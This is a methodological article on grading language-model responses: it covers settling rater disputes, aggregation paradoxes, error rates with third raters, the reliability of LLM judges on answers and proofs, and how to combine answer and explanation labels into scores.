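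A better rule is to give a fourth person the three reasons and ask them to check the disputed steps. This should add little work if such splits are rare. In one stage of *SafeTutors*, three workers labelled each item, and all three disagreed on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), which went to the senior researcher. Letting the third rater's label stand takes less work and always gives a result. It makes sense if that person is clearly more expert than the others, but otherwise it gives one opinion priority over two for no good reason.

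*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists discarding items without a majority as another common choice, but this has the same drawback as dropping responses on which a rater abstains. If the published score counts only fully correct explanations, a three-way split may not need resolving, because a majority of two raters has already judged the explanation not fully correct.

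### When majorities on the parts conflict with the verdict on the whole

A majority vote can also produce a result that most of the raters reject. Suppose three raters label both parts of a response:

| Rater | Final answer | Explanation | Wholly correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | yes |
| 2 | correct | incorrect | no |
| 3 | incorrect | correct | no |
| Majority | correct | correct | no |

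Each part has a majority of correct labels, so the response counts towards the joint score (the share of responses with both parts correct). But only rater 1 labelled both parts correct. The conflict comes entirely from combining the raters' labels, since no rater contradicted themselves.

Legal scholars found the same problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only the contract, another accepts only the breach, and the third accepts both. The defendant is liable if the court votes on each issue and draws the conclusion from the results, but wins by two votes to one if the court votes directly on liability.

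When there are more parts, majority votes on each part can conflict even with a unanimous overall judgement. List and Pettit give an example in which three employees vote on three conditions for giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, yet every condition has a majority in favour. The same could happen if three raters judge whether the answer is correct, whether the explanation is correct and whether the explanation leads to the answer. If each rater answers "no" to a different question, a majority will answer "yes" to each one, although no rater thinks the response is free of faults.

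List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem in general. No rule always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements, treats all the people alike, and decides every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. An evaluator has to give up at least one of these properties, and the natural choice is to have the raters vote only on the parts and derive the joint verdict from the final labels.

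There is also an argument from accuracy for this choice. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, show that voting on the parts is always better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, voting on the whole is sometimes more reliable, though usually it is not. The following figures illustrate the difference for three raters who each label a part correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes:

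| Response | Right joint verdict, voting on the parts | Right joint verdict, voting on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts correct | 80% | 70% |
| One part correct | 91% | 93% |
| Neither part correct | 99% | nearly 100% |

Voting on the parts is much better at recognising good responses and slightly worse at catching flawed ones. Where a false "wholly correct" would be dangerous, as in medical advice, an evaluator could send every response with a conflict like the one above to an expert. The evaluator can find these cases only if the third rater labels both parts, even when the first two disagree about only one. Otherwise nobody would learn that rater 3 thought the answer was wrong.

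### How much error a third rater removes

The benefit of a third rater depends heavily on how often the raters are wrong. Suppose there are only two labels and each rater makes mistakes at the same rate *e*, equally often in both directions and independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Dekoninck and colleagues used this formula to estimate an error rate of about 5% per judge from the 90.4% agreement in the Open Proof Corpus.

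A final label is wrong in two situations. The first two raters may make the same mistake, which has a probability of *e*². Or they may disagree and the third rater may choose the wrong side, which has a probability of 2*e*(1 − *e*) × *e*. Together these come to 3*e*² − 2*e*³. For 1,000 responses, this means:

| Error rate per rater | Disputes | Disputes settled wrongly | Agreed labels that are wrong | Wrong final labels |
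|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4.75 | 2.5 | 7.25 (0.7%) |
| 10% | 180 | 18 | 10 | 28 (2.8%) |
| 20% | 320 | 64 | 40 | 104 (10.4%) |

A third rater reduces the error rate to about a seventh when the raters are good, but only halves it when they are poor, even though poor raters produce more than three times as many disputes to settle. An expert who was wrong only 5% of the time would reduce the 104 wrong labels in the last row to 56, and an infallible one would reduce them to 40. If raters are wrong a fifth of the time, a better rubric or more training should therefore come before adjudication.

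The assumption that mistakes are equally common in both directions is doubtful for explanations. Most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus came from overlooked errors, so the judges probably accepted faulty proofs more often than they rejected valid ones. About 43% of the proofs were correct. In the extreme case where judges never reject a valid proof, 90.4% agreement means that each judge misses about 9% of the faulty ones. The average error rate is still about 5%, but after a third judge settles the disagreements, 1.4% of the labels would be wrong instead of 0.7%, and all the wrong labels would be faulty proofs marked correct.

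### Mistakes that both raters make

The assumption of independence matters more. If two raters each have error rate *e* and make the same mistake on a share *s* of the responses, they disagree on 2(*e* − *s*) of them, so each rater's error rate is half the disagreement rate plus *s*. For the Open Proof Corpus, that is 4.8% plus *s*, and the agreement figure alone doesn't determine *s*. If *s* were 5%, because some errors were too subtle for almost anyone to notice, each rater would be wrong 9.8% of the time, agreement would still be 90.4%, and a third rater could not correct the shared mistakes.

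Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for these shared mistakes. If two raters have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

s = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of items that both raters get wrong can't be larger than the smaller of their two error rates. With rates of 10% and 5%, independent raters would share mistakes on 0.5% of the items, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true, the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. For two raters who are each wrong 20% of the time, that correlation would double the shared mistakes from 4% to 8% of the items. The correlation may be higher or lower for human raters, but the errors of people who learned the subject from the same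 textbooks are probably at least somewhat correlated.

A procedure can look far more accurate than it is if its error estimate ignores shared mistakes and the final reviewer's errors. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a method for labelling historical documents that automatically accepts a label when two separate systems of models and people agree on it, and sends only the conflicts to a final reviewer. The paper gives the product of the two systems' error rates as an upper limit on the final error. That would hold only if the systems made independent mistakes and the final reviewer made none. If each system is wrong 5% of the time, the limit is 0.25%, but a reviewer who is also wrong 5% of the time would raise the error to about 0.7%, even if the systems' mistakes were independent.

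In Cecil and Freedman's study, many errors stayed hidden in this way. The first-pass annotators disagreed about 402 sections of the chatbots' responses, which a third rater would have reviewed anyway. But a model judge reported errors in another 389 sections where no annotator had marked one. The medical experts adjudicated 834 sections in all and confirmed about nine in ten of the model's reports. Even if every report they rejected was among the 389, the annotators had missed more than 300 errors.

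The true number is uncertain because the experts saw the model's comments before giving their final verdicts. When two experts adjudicated the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they chose "error" so often that this was barely more than chance (their chance-corrected agreement was 0.05). A third rater's label is better than no label, but it shouldn't be treated as the truth.

Ratings can also be suspicious when the raters agree. In *When raters disagree, then what*, Myford and Wolfe (2002) examined the third-rater procedure for the Test of Spoken English, using data from the April 1997 scoring session. They concluded that resolving obvious disagreements was not enough for quality control, because the procedure could miss other unusual ratings, and they recommended adding *fit analysis*. In this method, a statistical model predicts each rating from factors such as the speaker's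 ability and the rater's severity, and an expert reviews the sets of ratings that differ most from the predictions. When grading explanations, one warning sign would be two raters both rejecting one model's explanation but accepting almost the same explanation from three other models.

#### Auditing agreed labels

When an expert re-examines a random sample of agreed responses, the evaluator can also estimate how many shared mistakes remain. Suppose the first two raters agreed on 905 of 1,000 responses, and the expert checks 100 of the 905 at random and finds 4 with the wrong label. About 36 of the 905 are then probably wrong, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 90. Even if the expert found no mistakes in the sample, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Most shared mistakes are probably errors that both raters overlooked, so auditing a larger share of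 the explanations that both labelled correct is worthwhile, as long as the evaluator adjusts for the uneven sampling when estimating the total.

Looking for contradictions is a cheaper way to find mistakes that raters share, and it needs no expert. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one mistake, because both accepted the false one. An evaluator with several models' responses to the same question can look for explanations that contradict each other but that both raters labelled correct. Finding none is only weak evidence that the raters share no mistakes, because raters who accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves. In one example from Gorbett and colleagues, two raters share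 ten mistakes but contradict themselves in only six.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers would rather use all the labels than reduce them to one by a vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* points out that majority voting assumes everyone is equally reliable, which is often untrue. Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gives a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true labels. The calculation starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's choice. It uses the guess to estimate how often each rater mistakes one label for another, then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

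The resulting label can differ from the majority's. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two others 70% of the time, and that half of all explanations are correct. If the most accurate rater labels an explanation correct and the other two label it incorrect, the odds that it is correct are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70)², or about 3.5 to 1. The method would therefore label it correct, with a probability of 78%. An evaluator could send explanations whose labels have probabilities near 50% to another expert.

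However, the method needs more data than a third rater usually provides. With two possible labels and three raters, there are seven unknowns: the true share of correct responses and two error rates for each rater. If the third rater sees only the disputes, the counts provide five independent figures, so different sets of error rates will fit equally well. Having the third rater also label a random sample of agreed responses can supply the other two, which is another reason for an audit. The method also usually assumes that, given the true label, raters make mistakes independently. Two raters who tend to make the same mistakes will agree with each other and may look more reliable than a third who labels those responses correctly.

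Other researchers question whether there is always one true label. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion. Four annotators labeled how one sentence related to another, for example as contradicting it, and explained each label. In a second round, they read everyone's labels and explanations and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it. Otherwise the label stayed, even if it conflicted with another.

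The same test would be easy to add to a grading exercise. After both raters have recorded their labels, each reads the two reasons without names and says whether each is sound. A rater who rejects their own reason has probably made a careless mistake. If both raters stand by their labels, the rubric may allow either label, or one rater may be too proud to admit a mistake.

In practice, a single score requires one label or number for each response, but the number can be a fraction. In one analysis, Cecil and Freedman gave a section a value such as 0.33 or 0.66 when its adjudicators disagreed. In the invented exercise, counting each explanation that only one rater labelled correct as half correct would give the model a score of 49%, the average of the two raters' totals.

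Fractional labels suit disputes in which both labels are defensible, such as whether a pupil could fill in a missing step. They suit disputes about whether step 4 divides by zero less well, because one rater is wrong and a careful expert can find out which. It seems best to settle disputes of fact, mark the remaining cases as borderline, and publish the original labels along with the final ones so that others can apply a different rule to the same data.

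## When a language model does the rating

Having two people label every response is slow and expensive, so many evaluators give part of the work to a model judge. When given an answer key, the best judges label final answers almost exactly as people do. They are less reliable on explanations, so an evaluator may be able to trust a judge's labels for final answers but not for explanations.

### Final answers

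*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* presents IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad benchmarks with an answer grader built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader finds the final answer in a response and decides whether it means the same as the answer key. On 800 responses that human experts also graded, it rejected 274 of the 275 answers the experts called wrong and accepted 517 of the 525 they called right. These counts give a kappa of 0.98.

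Newer judges do at least as well on harder material. MathArena, which now draws its questions from recent research papers, once compared answers using a program that manipulates formulas, but the program needed more and more manual correction as the answers became harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena replaced the program with a model judge in August 2026, and that the judge agreed with the established label on 99.65% of all the earlier responses.

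A weak judge can misgrade an answer even when it is given the key. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) includes a question about which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The key and the response both named Hermann Müller, but Mistral 7B, a small model, marked the response wrong on the grounds that the minister had been Gustav Stresemann.

### Good averages, poor single labels

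The IMO-Bench researchers also built a proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. Experts had already scored 840 proofs by 14 models. The researchers ran the grader on the same proofs and averaged the scores for each model. The correlation between the expert averages and the automatic ones was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, it was 0.87.

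These figures are weak evidence that the grader labels any one proof correctly. Its most common mistake was to confuse incorrect proofs with partially correct ones, which changes a score by only one point out of seven on the 7-6-1-0 scale. Experts also gave the models widely different scores on the advanced problems, from under 3% to 66%, with most below 25%. A few strong models can produce a high correlation even if the grader puts the weaker ones in the wrong order.

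Random mistakes also tend to cancel out in an average. Suppose nine models write 100 explanations each, of which 10 are correct for the weakest model, 20 for the next, and so on up to 90. A judge that gets one label in four wrong, at random, will mark about 30 of the weakest model's explanations correct and about 70 of the strongest model's. The correlation between its scores and the true scores will still be about 0.95, even though the gap between the best and worst models has halved. If two models' true scores differ by 4 points, the judge will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

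A separate IMO-Bench test measured how often models labeled individual proofs correctly. Models sorted 1,000 proofs into correct, almost correct, partially correct and incorrect, with roughly equal numbers of each. OpenAI's o3 did best, choosing the right label 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the models saw only the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or guidelines, so the lack of averaging is not the only reason the result looks so much worse.

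Language models seem to have particular trouble with the middle labels. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the IMO-Bench proof grader often gave intermediate proofs one of the extreme labels, and rated 98 of the "almost correct" ones as correct. A revised grader recognised more of the intermediate proofs and was about 4 percentage points more accurate overall, but it recognised fewer of the fully correct ones. If a grading scale includes a "partially correct" label, the judge is likely to be least reliable on that label.

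### Comparing a judge with people

The Open Proof Corpus reports much better results for model raters. Dekoninck and colleagues had models label 292 of its proofs as correct or incorrect. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when they took the majority label from five runs. The corpus's human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, and the researchers conclude that models judge proofs at a human level.

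The 89% and 54% figures are not directly comparable, because chance agreement is more likely with two labels than with IMO-Bench's four. An evaluator who called all 292 proofs incorrect would have been right 64% of the time. The difference is still large after correcting for chance. If GPT-5 used the two labels in about the right proportions, its kappa was about 0.77, compared with about 0.39 for o3 on the four-label test.

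The human and model figures in the Open Proof Corpus also measure slightly different things. The human figure is the rate at which two people agreed on about 500 proofs from the whole collection. The model figure is the rate at which a model matched the human label, which is assumed to be correct, on a different set of proofs. If each human label has a 5% chance of being wrong, as Dekoninck and colleagues estimate, a judge that never made a mistake would match only about 95% of them. After adjusting for wrong labels, GPT-5 would be wrong on about 6% of the proofs, close to the 5% for a person. Both error estimates are too low if people and GPT-5 overlook the same errors.

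With 292 proofs, the margin of error on GPT-5's figure is about 3.5 percentage points, so we can't tell from this data which is better. GPT-5 seems about as good as one careful person at judging pass or fail on contest proofs, mostly at high-school level.

### Where things stood in late 2026

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues had two leading models and four smaller open ones judge three sets of olympiad proofs without reference solutions. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of faulty proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to 25% less likely than the leading ones to give the same verdict three times in a row.

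The wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it made the model reject sound proofs. A judge's accuracy figure therefore applies only to the model and prompt that were tested, and an evaluator who rewrites the prompt has to test the judge again.

Later studies found that good judges can err in opposite directions. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict, and accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, so it would give almost any model a higher score than GPT-5.5 would.

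On finer scales, model judges were still behind experts in October 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems to make 48 test cases, which experts scored from 0 to 7. The quadratic weighted kappa between two experts was 0.76. With ordinary prompting, every model was below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. The sample is small, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

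There is little evidence on how well language models grade research-level proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests on 16 proofs that mathematicians had refereed, only three of which were correct. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, relies on three votes by GPT-5.5. One of its researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% among accepted proofs, and it doesn't show how many correct proofs the judge rejected.

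None of these judges belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 series, which solves much harder problems, and the newest models may well judge better too. But *Beyond Benchmarks* still calls the verification of model-written proofs "extremely challenging", and MathArena avoids the task where it can. One of its benchmarks asks models to prove statements known to be false. Any such proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to check whether a response claims to have one. The judge agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses, and the person was wrong on three of the other five.

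### Known faults and what helps

#### Proofs that only look complete

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofGrader, a grader based on o3, and read 50 solutions where its score was far from the expert score. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the rubric's structure or used impressive techniques, even when their central claims were false. It also treated fatal gaps as small omissions. But it was too harsh about as often, for example when it deducted marks twice for the same flaw.

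Naik and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Sometimes the judge repeats the faulty argument in its own words and approves it. At other times it fills a gap in the proof with its own argument and gives the proof credit for it, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the triangle problem in the school mathematics study described earlier.

A marking scheme improves a model's grading more than a reference solution does. In the study by Ma and colleagues, o3's scores differed from the expert scores by an average of 1.68 points out of 7 when it had no context. A reference solution reduced this to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96. The improvement was largest for poor proofs, which o3 overrated by 1.7 points without context.

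The remedy depends on having the right scheme. When Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' scheme with one a model had written for the same problem, the grader's scores moved away from the experts' again. In two-part grading, the judge should therefore receive the same list of required steps as the human raters.

More suspicious instructions also help. Naik and colleagues found twelve prompts that together led one small model to identify all but 3 of 140 errors. One has the judge repair the proof and fail it if it needed repairs, which makes use of the judge's habit of filling gaps. But some of these prompts also caused up to 37% of correct proofs to be rejected. They therefore combined a general prompt, run five times, with seven specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts were favourable. This raised balanced accuracy by up to 9 percentage points and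 made the small models much more consistent, but it takes twelve calls per proof.

#### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had experts label 1,200 responses, most of them to questions about business and finance. A response counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong, so a single label covered both answer and explanation. The researchers also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself. The table gives the kappa between GPT-4o and the experts:

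| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the pattern held for all five judges in the study, because a judge that makes a mistake on a question is likely to accept the same mistake from another model. This is a problem for evaluators, who most need a reliable judge on the hardest questions.

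The remedy is to give the judge a reference answer that somebody has checked. Model-written references that experts had verified worked almost as well as the experts' own (average kappas of 0.61 and 0.69). Unverified references are risky because they are often wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found faults in 15 of 40 references that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark. A wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, deliberately altered references lowered the judges' average kappa from 0.46 to 0.21.

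Giving a model judge a reference answer or solution helps it less with grading explanations than with grading answers. In the Open Proof Corpus, adding the official solution changed the judges' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and GPT-5 did not improve. Yeadon and colleagues found that knowing the right answer did not visibly help judges catch faulty reasoning that led to it. An evaluator can at least have the judge answer every question before grading, and send the explanations to human raters wherever the judge's answer disagrees with the key.

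#### The judge's own output

Judges often do worse on responses from their own model family. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of four models were least accurate when grading their own proofs. o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the proofs by each of the other three models. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more wrong responses when grading their own, and that giving them expert references reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

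Models can rate their own work too high or too low. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.4 points out of 7, whereas o3 underrated its own by 0.4. An evaluator therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's self-ratings.

When an evaluation covers models from every leading company, it seems better to have the same two judges, from different companies, grade every response. The usual advice is to use a judge from a different company than the model being graded, which is easy with one model but impossible for a single judge to satisfy with all of them. Giving each model a different judge from outside its family would make the scores incomparable, because judges differ so much in strictness. If the two judges rank the models differently, people need to label the responses that cause the difference.

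### First rater, second rater or arbiter

When a model is the *first rater*, it labels every response and people label only a sample. This suits final answers, where the model makes so few mistakes that most of the work of labeling every response by hand would be wasted. It is riskier for explanations, because the model's mistakes outside the sample remain in the published score.

A model used as a *second rater* labels every response independently of a person, and another person settles the disputes. In the earlier invented exercise with 500 responses and 15% disputes, this takes 575 human judgements instead of 1,075. This is probably the best way to use a model judge on explanations. A person and a model are less likely to make the same mistakes than two copies of the same model, and a model doesn't get tired. Cecil and Freedman's model judge, for instance, reported errors in hundreds of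 passages that the human annotators had passed.

A model used as an *arbiter* decides only the disputes. In Badshah and Sajjad's DAFE, the two raters are also models. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each compare a short answer with the key and label it true or false. When they disagree, GPT-3.5-turbo gives a third verdict and the majority wins. The raters disagreed on 1,318 of 7,500 answers (18%), and arbitration cost about 59 US cents. On one set of ambiguous questions, arbitration raised the kappa with human raters from 0.47 to 0.77 for one model's answers, and from 0.88 to 0.91 for another's, where there were fewer disagreements to settle.

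DAFE graded only final answers against an answer key, so its success is no evidence that a model can settle disputes about explanations. Those disputes tend to be the hard cases, where a model judge is weakest, so a person should normally decide them.

Like a human third rater, an arbiter is used only when the first two judges disagree, so it can't correct mistakes they share. In the DAFE experiments, a judge accepted 1 January 2023 as the date of an American football match, although the date in the answer key was 24 November 2024. If the other judge had accepted it too, the wrong label would have stood. Related models are especially likely to share mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's output. This fits the correlation between models' errors that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

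Naik and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in every model they examined, and the prompts they had tuned on one model also improved the others. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, combined three cheap judges and passed a proof only if all three did. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. Unanimity is the right rule when a false pass is a serious error, but it can't remove errors that all the judges miss. Running one judge many times helps even less. Ospanov and colleagues took the majority grade from 16 runs and improved agreement with experts by only about 5%, mainly because the grades became more stable.

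### Validating a judge

Published results can help an evaluator choose a judge, but they can't replace a test on the evaluator's own questions. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings. Develop the prompt on other questions, so that the test is fair.
2. Draw a random sample of responses from every model in the exercise. Have two people label them independently, without seeing the judge's labels, and settle their disagreements.
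3. Compare the judge with each person, and the two people with each other, on the same responses. This avoids the mismatch in the Open Proof Corpus figures.
4. Report the final answer and the explanation separately, with the full table of labels for each. Count faulty explanations that the judge passed separately from sound ones that it rejected.
5. Break down the results for explanations by the four combinations of correct and incorrect answers and explanations, by the model that wrote the response, and by whether the judge could answer the question itself.
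6. Have an expert re-examine the disagreements, along with some of the agreements, since the human label may be the wrong one.
7. Repeat the test whenever the judge, the prompt or the kind of question changes.

The breakdown in step 5 matters because a judge can do well overall and fail exactly where two-part grading is supposed to help. In this invented sample of 200 responses, the judge labels every final answer correctly, and the explanations have two labels:

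| People's labels | Responses | Judge agrees on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation correct | 120 | 114 (95%) |
| Only the answer correct | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Only the explanation correct | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Neither correct | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| All | 200 | 173 (86.5%) |

Despite an overall figure of 86.5%, the judge misses half of the faulty explanations that come with right answers, probably because the right answer makes them look sound. The human raters mark the explanation as faulty for 30 of the 150 right answers (20%). The judge flags only 21 (14%), and six of those are false alarms.

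With only 30 responses in that row, the true rate of agreement could be from about 33% to 67%. Since the final-answer labels are easy to get and reliable, the evaluator can use them to add more responses with right answers to the sample, then weight the rows by their real frequency when calculating an overall figure. If the judge still does badly in that row, people should label the explanations of right answers, and the judge can do the rest.

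### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an evaluator can sometimes avoid rating the logic by using Lean, a programming language in which a proof is code and a small trusted program checks that every step follows. If the check succeeds, neither a person nor a model judge has to look for gaps.

Somebody still has to check that the code proves the right theorem. Suppose a careless translation of a problem assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about it. So for MathArena's Lean benchmark, a researcher experienced in Lean compares each formal statement with the claim in the original paper.

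The submitted proof must also prove that same statement. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, uses two independent checkers to compare the theorem and its definitions with the reference version, and it forbids models from adding assumptions. If a model proves the opposite of the expected answer, the organisers suspend the problem and review its wording.

An explanation in ordinary language may contain errors that the Lean proof does not, so the proof does not determine the explanation's label. *OpenFrontiers* reports any such text separately and leaves it out of the main score. Most explanations outside mathematics, such as the reasons for a medical diagnosis, have no formal version to check.

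## Turning two labels into reported scores

Once every response has a final label for its answer and another for its explanation, the evaluator turns the labels into a few scores. Different ways of scoring the same labels can give results more than 30 percentage points apart and rank models differently, so it helps to start from the full table. The table below continues the invented exercise in which two raters labelled 100 responses and a third settled their disagreements.

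| Final answer | Explanation correct | Explanation partially correct | Explanation incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 21 | 13 | 81 |
| Partially correct | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 51 | 28 | 21 | 100 |

### What each score measures

An evaluator could report any of these six figures:

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
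| Answer accuracy | 81 / 100 | 81% | How often is the final answer right? |
| Correct explanations | 51 / 100 | 51% | How often is the explanation right, whatever the answer? |
| Joint score | 47 / 100 | 47% | How often is the whole response right? |
| Correct explanations among correct answers | 47 / 81 | 58% | If the answer is right, how likely is the explanation to be right too? |
| Average, with half credit | (84 + 65) / 200 | 74.5% | What share of the marks does the model earn if each part carries half of them? |
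| Product, with half credit | 58.75 / 100 | 58.8% | What share does it earn if a fault in one part also reduces the credit for the other? |

In the last two rows, "partially correct" is worth half a point. The answers earn 81 + 3 = 84 points and the explanations 51 + 14 = 65. For the product, the evaluator multiplies the two marks of each response and then adds up the results. The 47 responses with both parts correct earn a full point each, the 22 with one part correct and the other partially correct earn half a point each, the 3 with both parts partially correct earn a quarter each, and the rest earn nothing.

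The joint score suits a user who will act on the whole response, such as a patient following medical advice. The 58% suits a teacher who has the answer key, throws away responses with wrong answers and gives the remaining explanations to a class. The average is the hardest to interpret, because it depends only on the two labels' totals, not on how the labels are paired. It also gives half a point to each of the 13 responses with a right answer and an incorrect explanation.

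Publishing only the two totals, 81% for correct answers and 51% for correct explanations, leaves the joint score uncertain. It could be as high as 51%, if every correct explanation came with a correct answer, or as low as 32%, if all 49 faulty explanations came with correct answers.

Even the joint score can hide important differences. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tests whether models can work out what other people think by having them choose an answer and a reason from lists. Two models, Jev and Luna, got both parts right in 78.2% and 77.6% of cases. But 7.5% of Jev's responses were invalid or failed, compared with under 0.1% of Luna's. Jev's joint score among usable responses was about 85%, so a developer might raise its overall score a good deal just by fixing the output format.

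Every model in that test also chose the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason. For Llama, the shares were 23.8% and 13.0%. The invented table has the opposite imbalance, with 34 responses in which only the answer is correct and 4 in which only the explanation is. Picking a reason from a list is presumably easier than writing one.

### Scoring the parts as a pair or individually

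Science educators have faced the same choice with two-tier tests. *Pair scoring* gives a point only if the answer and the reason are both right, like the joint score. *Individual scoring* gives one point for each part that is right. For the invented table, the score is 47% with pair scoring and (81 + 51) / 200 = 66% with individual scoring.

*Multilevel Rasch modeling of two-tier multiple choice test* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the trade-off between pair scoring and individual scoring. Pair scoring gives credit only when the answer and the reason are both right, which limits credit for lucky guesses but also denies it to students who partly understand. Individual scoring marks the answer and the reason separately, so students can earn credit for partial understanding, but also for guessing one part correctly. If a question has four answers and four reasons, a student who picks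 both at random earns 25% of the marks on average under individual scoring, but only about 6% under pair scoring.

Individual scoring also gives the same score to a response with only a correct answer and a response with only a correct explanation. In the invented table, 38 responses would earn one of the two points, and the score wouldn't show that 34 of them earned it for the answer.

Xiao and colleagues compared several scoring methods on data from four quite different populations that took the Lawson test, a widely used test of scientific reasoning. They used Rasch analysis, which places the difficulty of questions and the ability of students on a single scale, to see how well each method fitted the data. No method was best for every population and type of question. A mixture of methods, tailored to the test and the population, gave the most reliable fit.

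An evaluator of language models probably doesn't need such a mixture. A good statistical fit shows that the scores behave consistently, but the right score still depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Publishing how often each combination of labels occurred is simpler. Zhou, Liu and colleagues similarly analyse the patterns of students' answers and reasons on part of the Lawson test, because its two-tier format had led to several ways of scoring.

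### Multiplying the two scores

*e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images and explain their answers, uses multiplication for its overall score:

overall score = task score × explanation score

The task score is usually accuracy. The explanation score is the average rating, from 0 to 1, of explanations that came with right answers. Multiplying the two gives the average explanation rating over all responses, with explanations for wrong answers rated zero. The researchers chose this formula so that a model could not score well by writing a few good explanations and neglecting the task. For the invented table it gives 0.81 × 0.71 = 57.5%, slightly less than the 58.8% above because partially correct answers count as zero.

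The formula can change the ranking. On one of the benchmark's three datasets, the model RVT had better explanations than PJ-X (67.1 against 65.4 out of 100) but answered fewer questions correctly (68.6 against 76.4), so its overall score was lower (46.0 against 49.9). That seems fair for a user who needs both correct answers and good explanations, but someone choosing a model only to explain known answers might prefer RVT.

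The benchmark's researchers assume that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false, which they describe as a simplification. This assumption gives no credit to a response like C in the pen example, which worked out the right price and then miscopied it. Multiplying accuracy by the explanation score also hides whether a model is weaker at answering or explaining, since 90% accuracy with a 50% explanation score gives the same 45% as 50% accuracy with a 90% explanation score.

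Another problem with reporting the explanation score alone is that each model's score covers a different set of questions. A weak model may answer only the easy ones correctly, and those are probably also the easiest to explain. The benchmark's researchers decided against fixing this by using only questions that every model answered correctly, because that would bias the set towards whatever the weakest model could answer. The joint score avoids the problem by including every question.

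### Scaling up from a sample

Grading every explanation is often too expensive, so evaluators grade every answer and then label the explanations for only a sample of them. If the sample contains a larger share of wrong answers than the full set, evaluators have to reweight its percentages.

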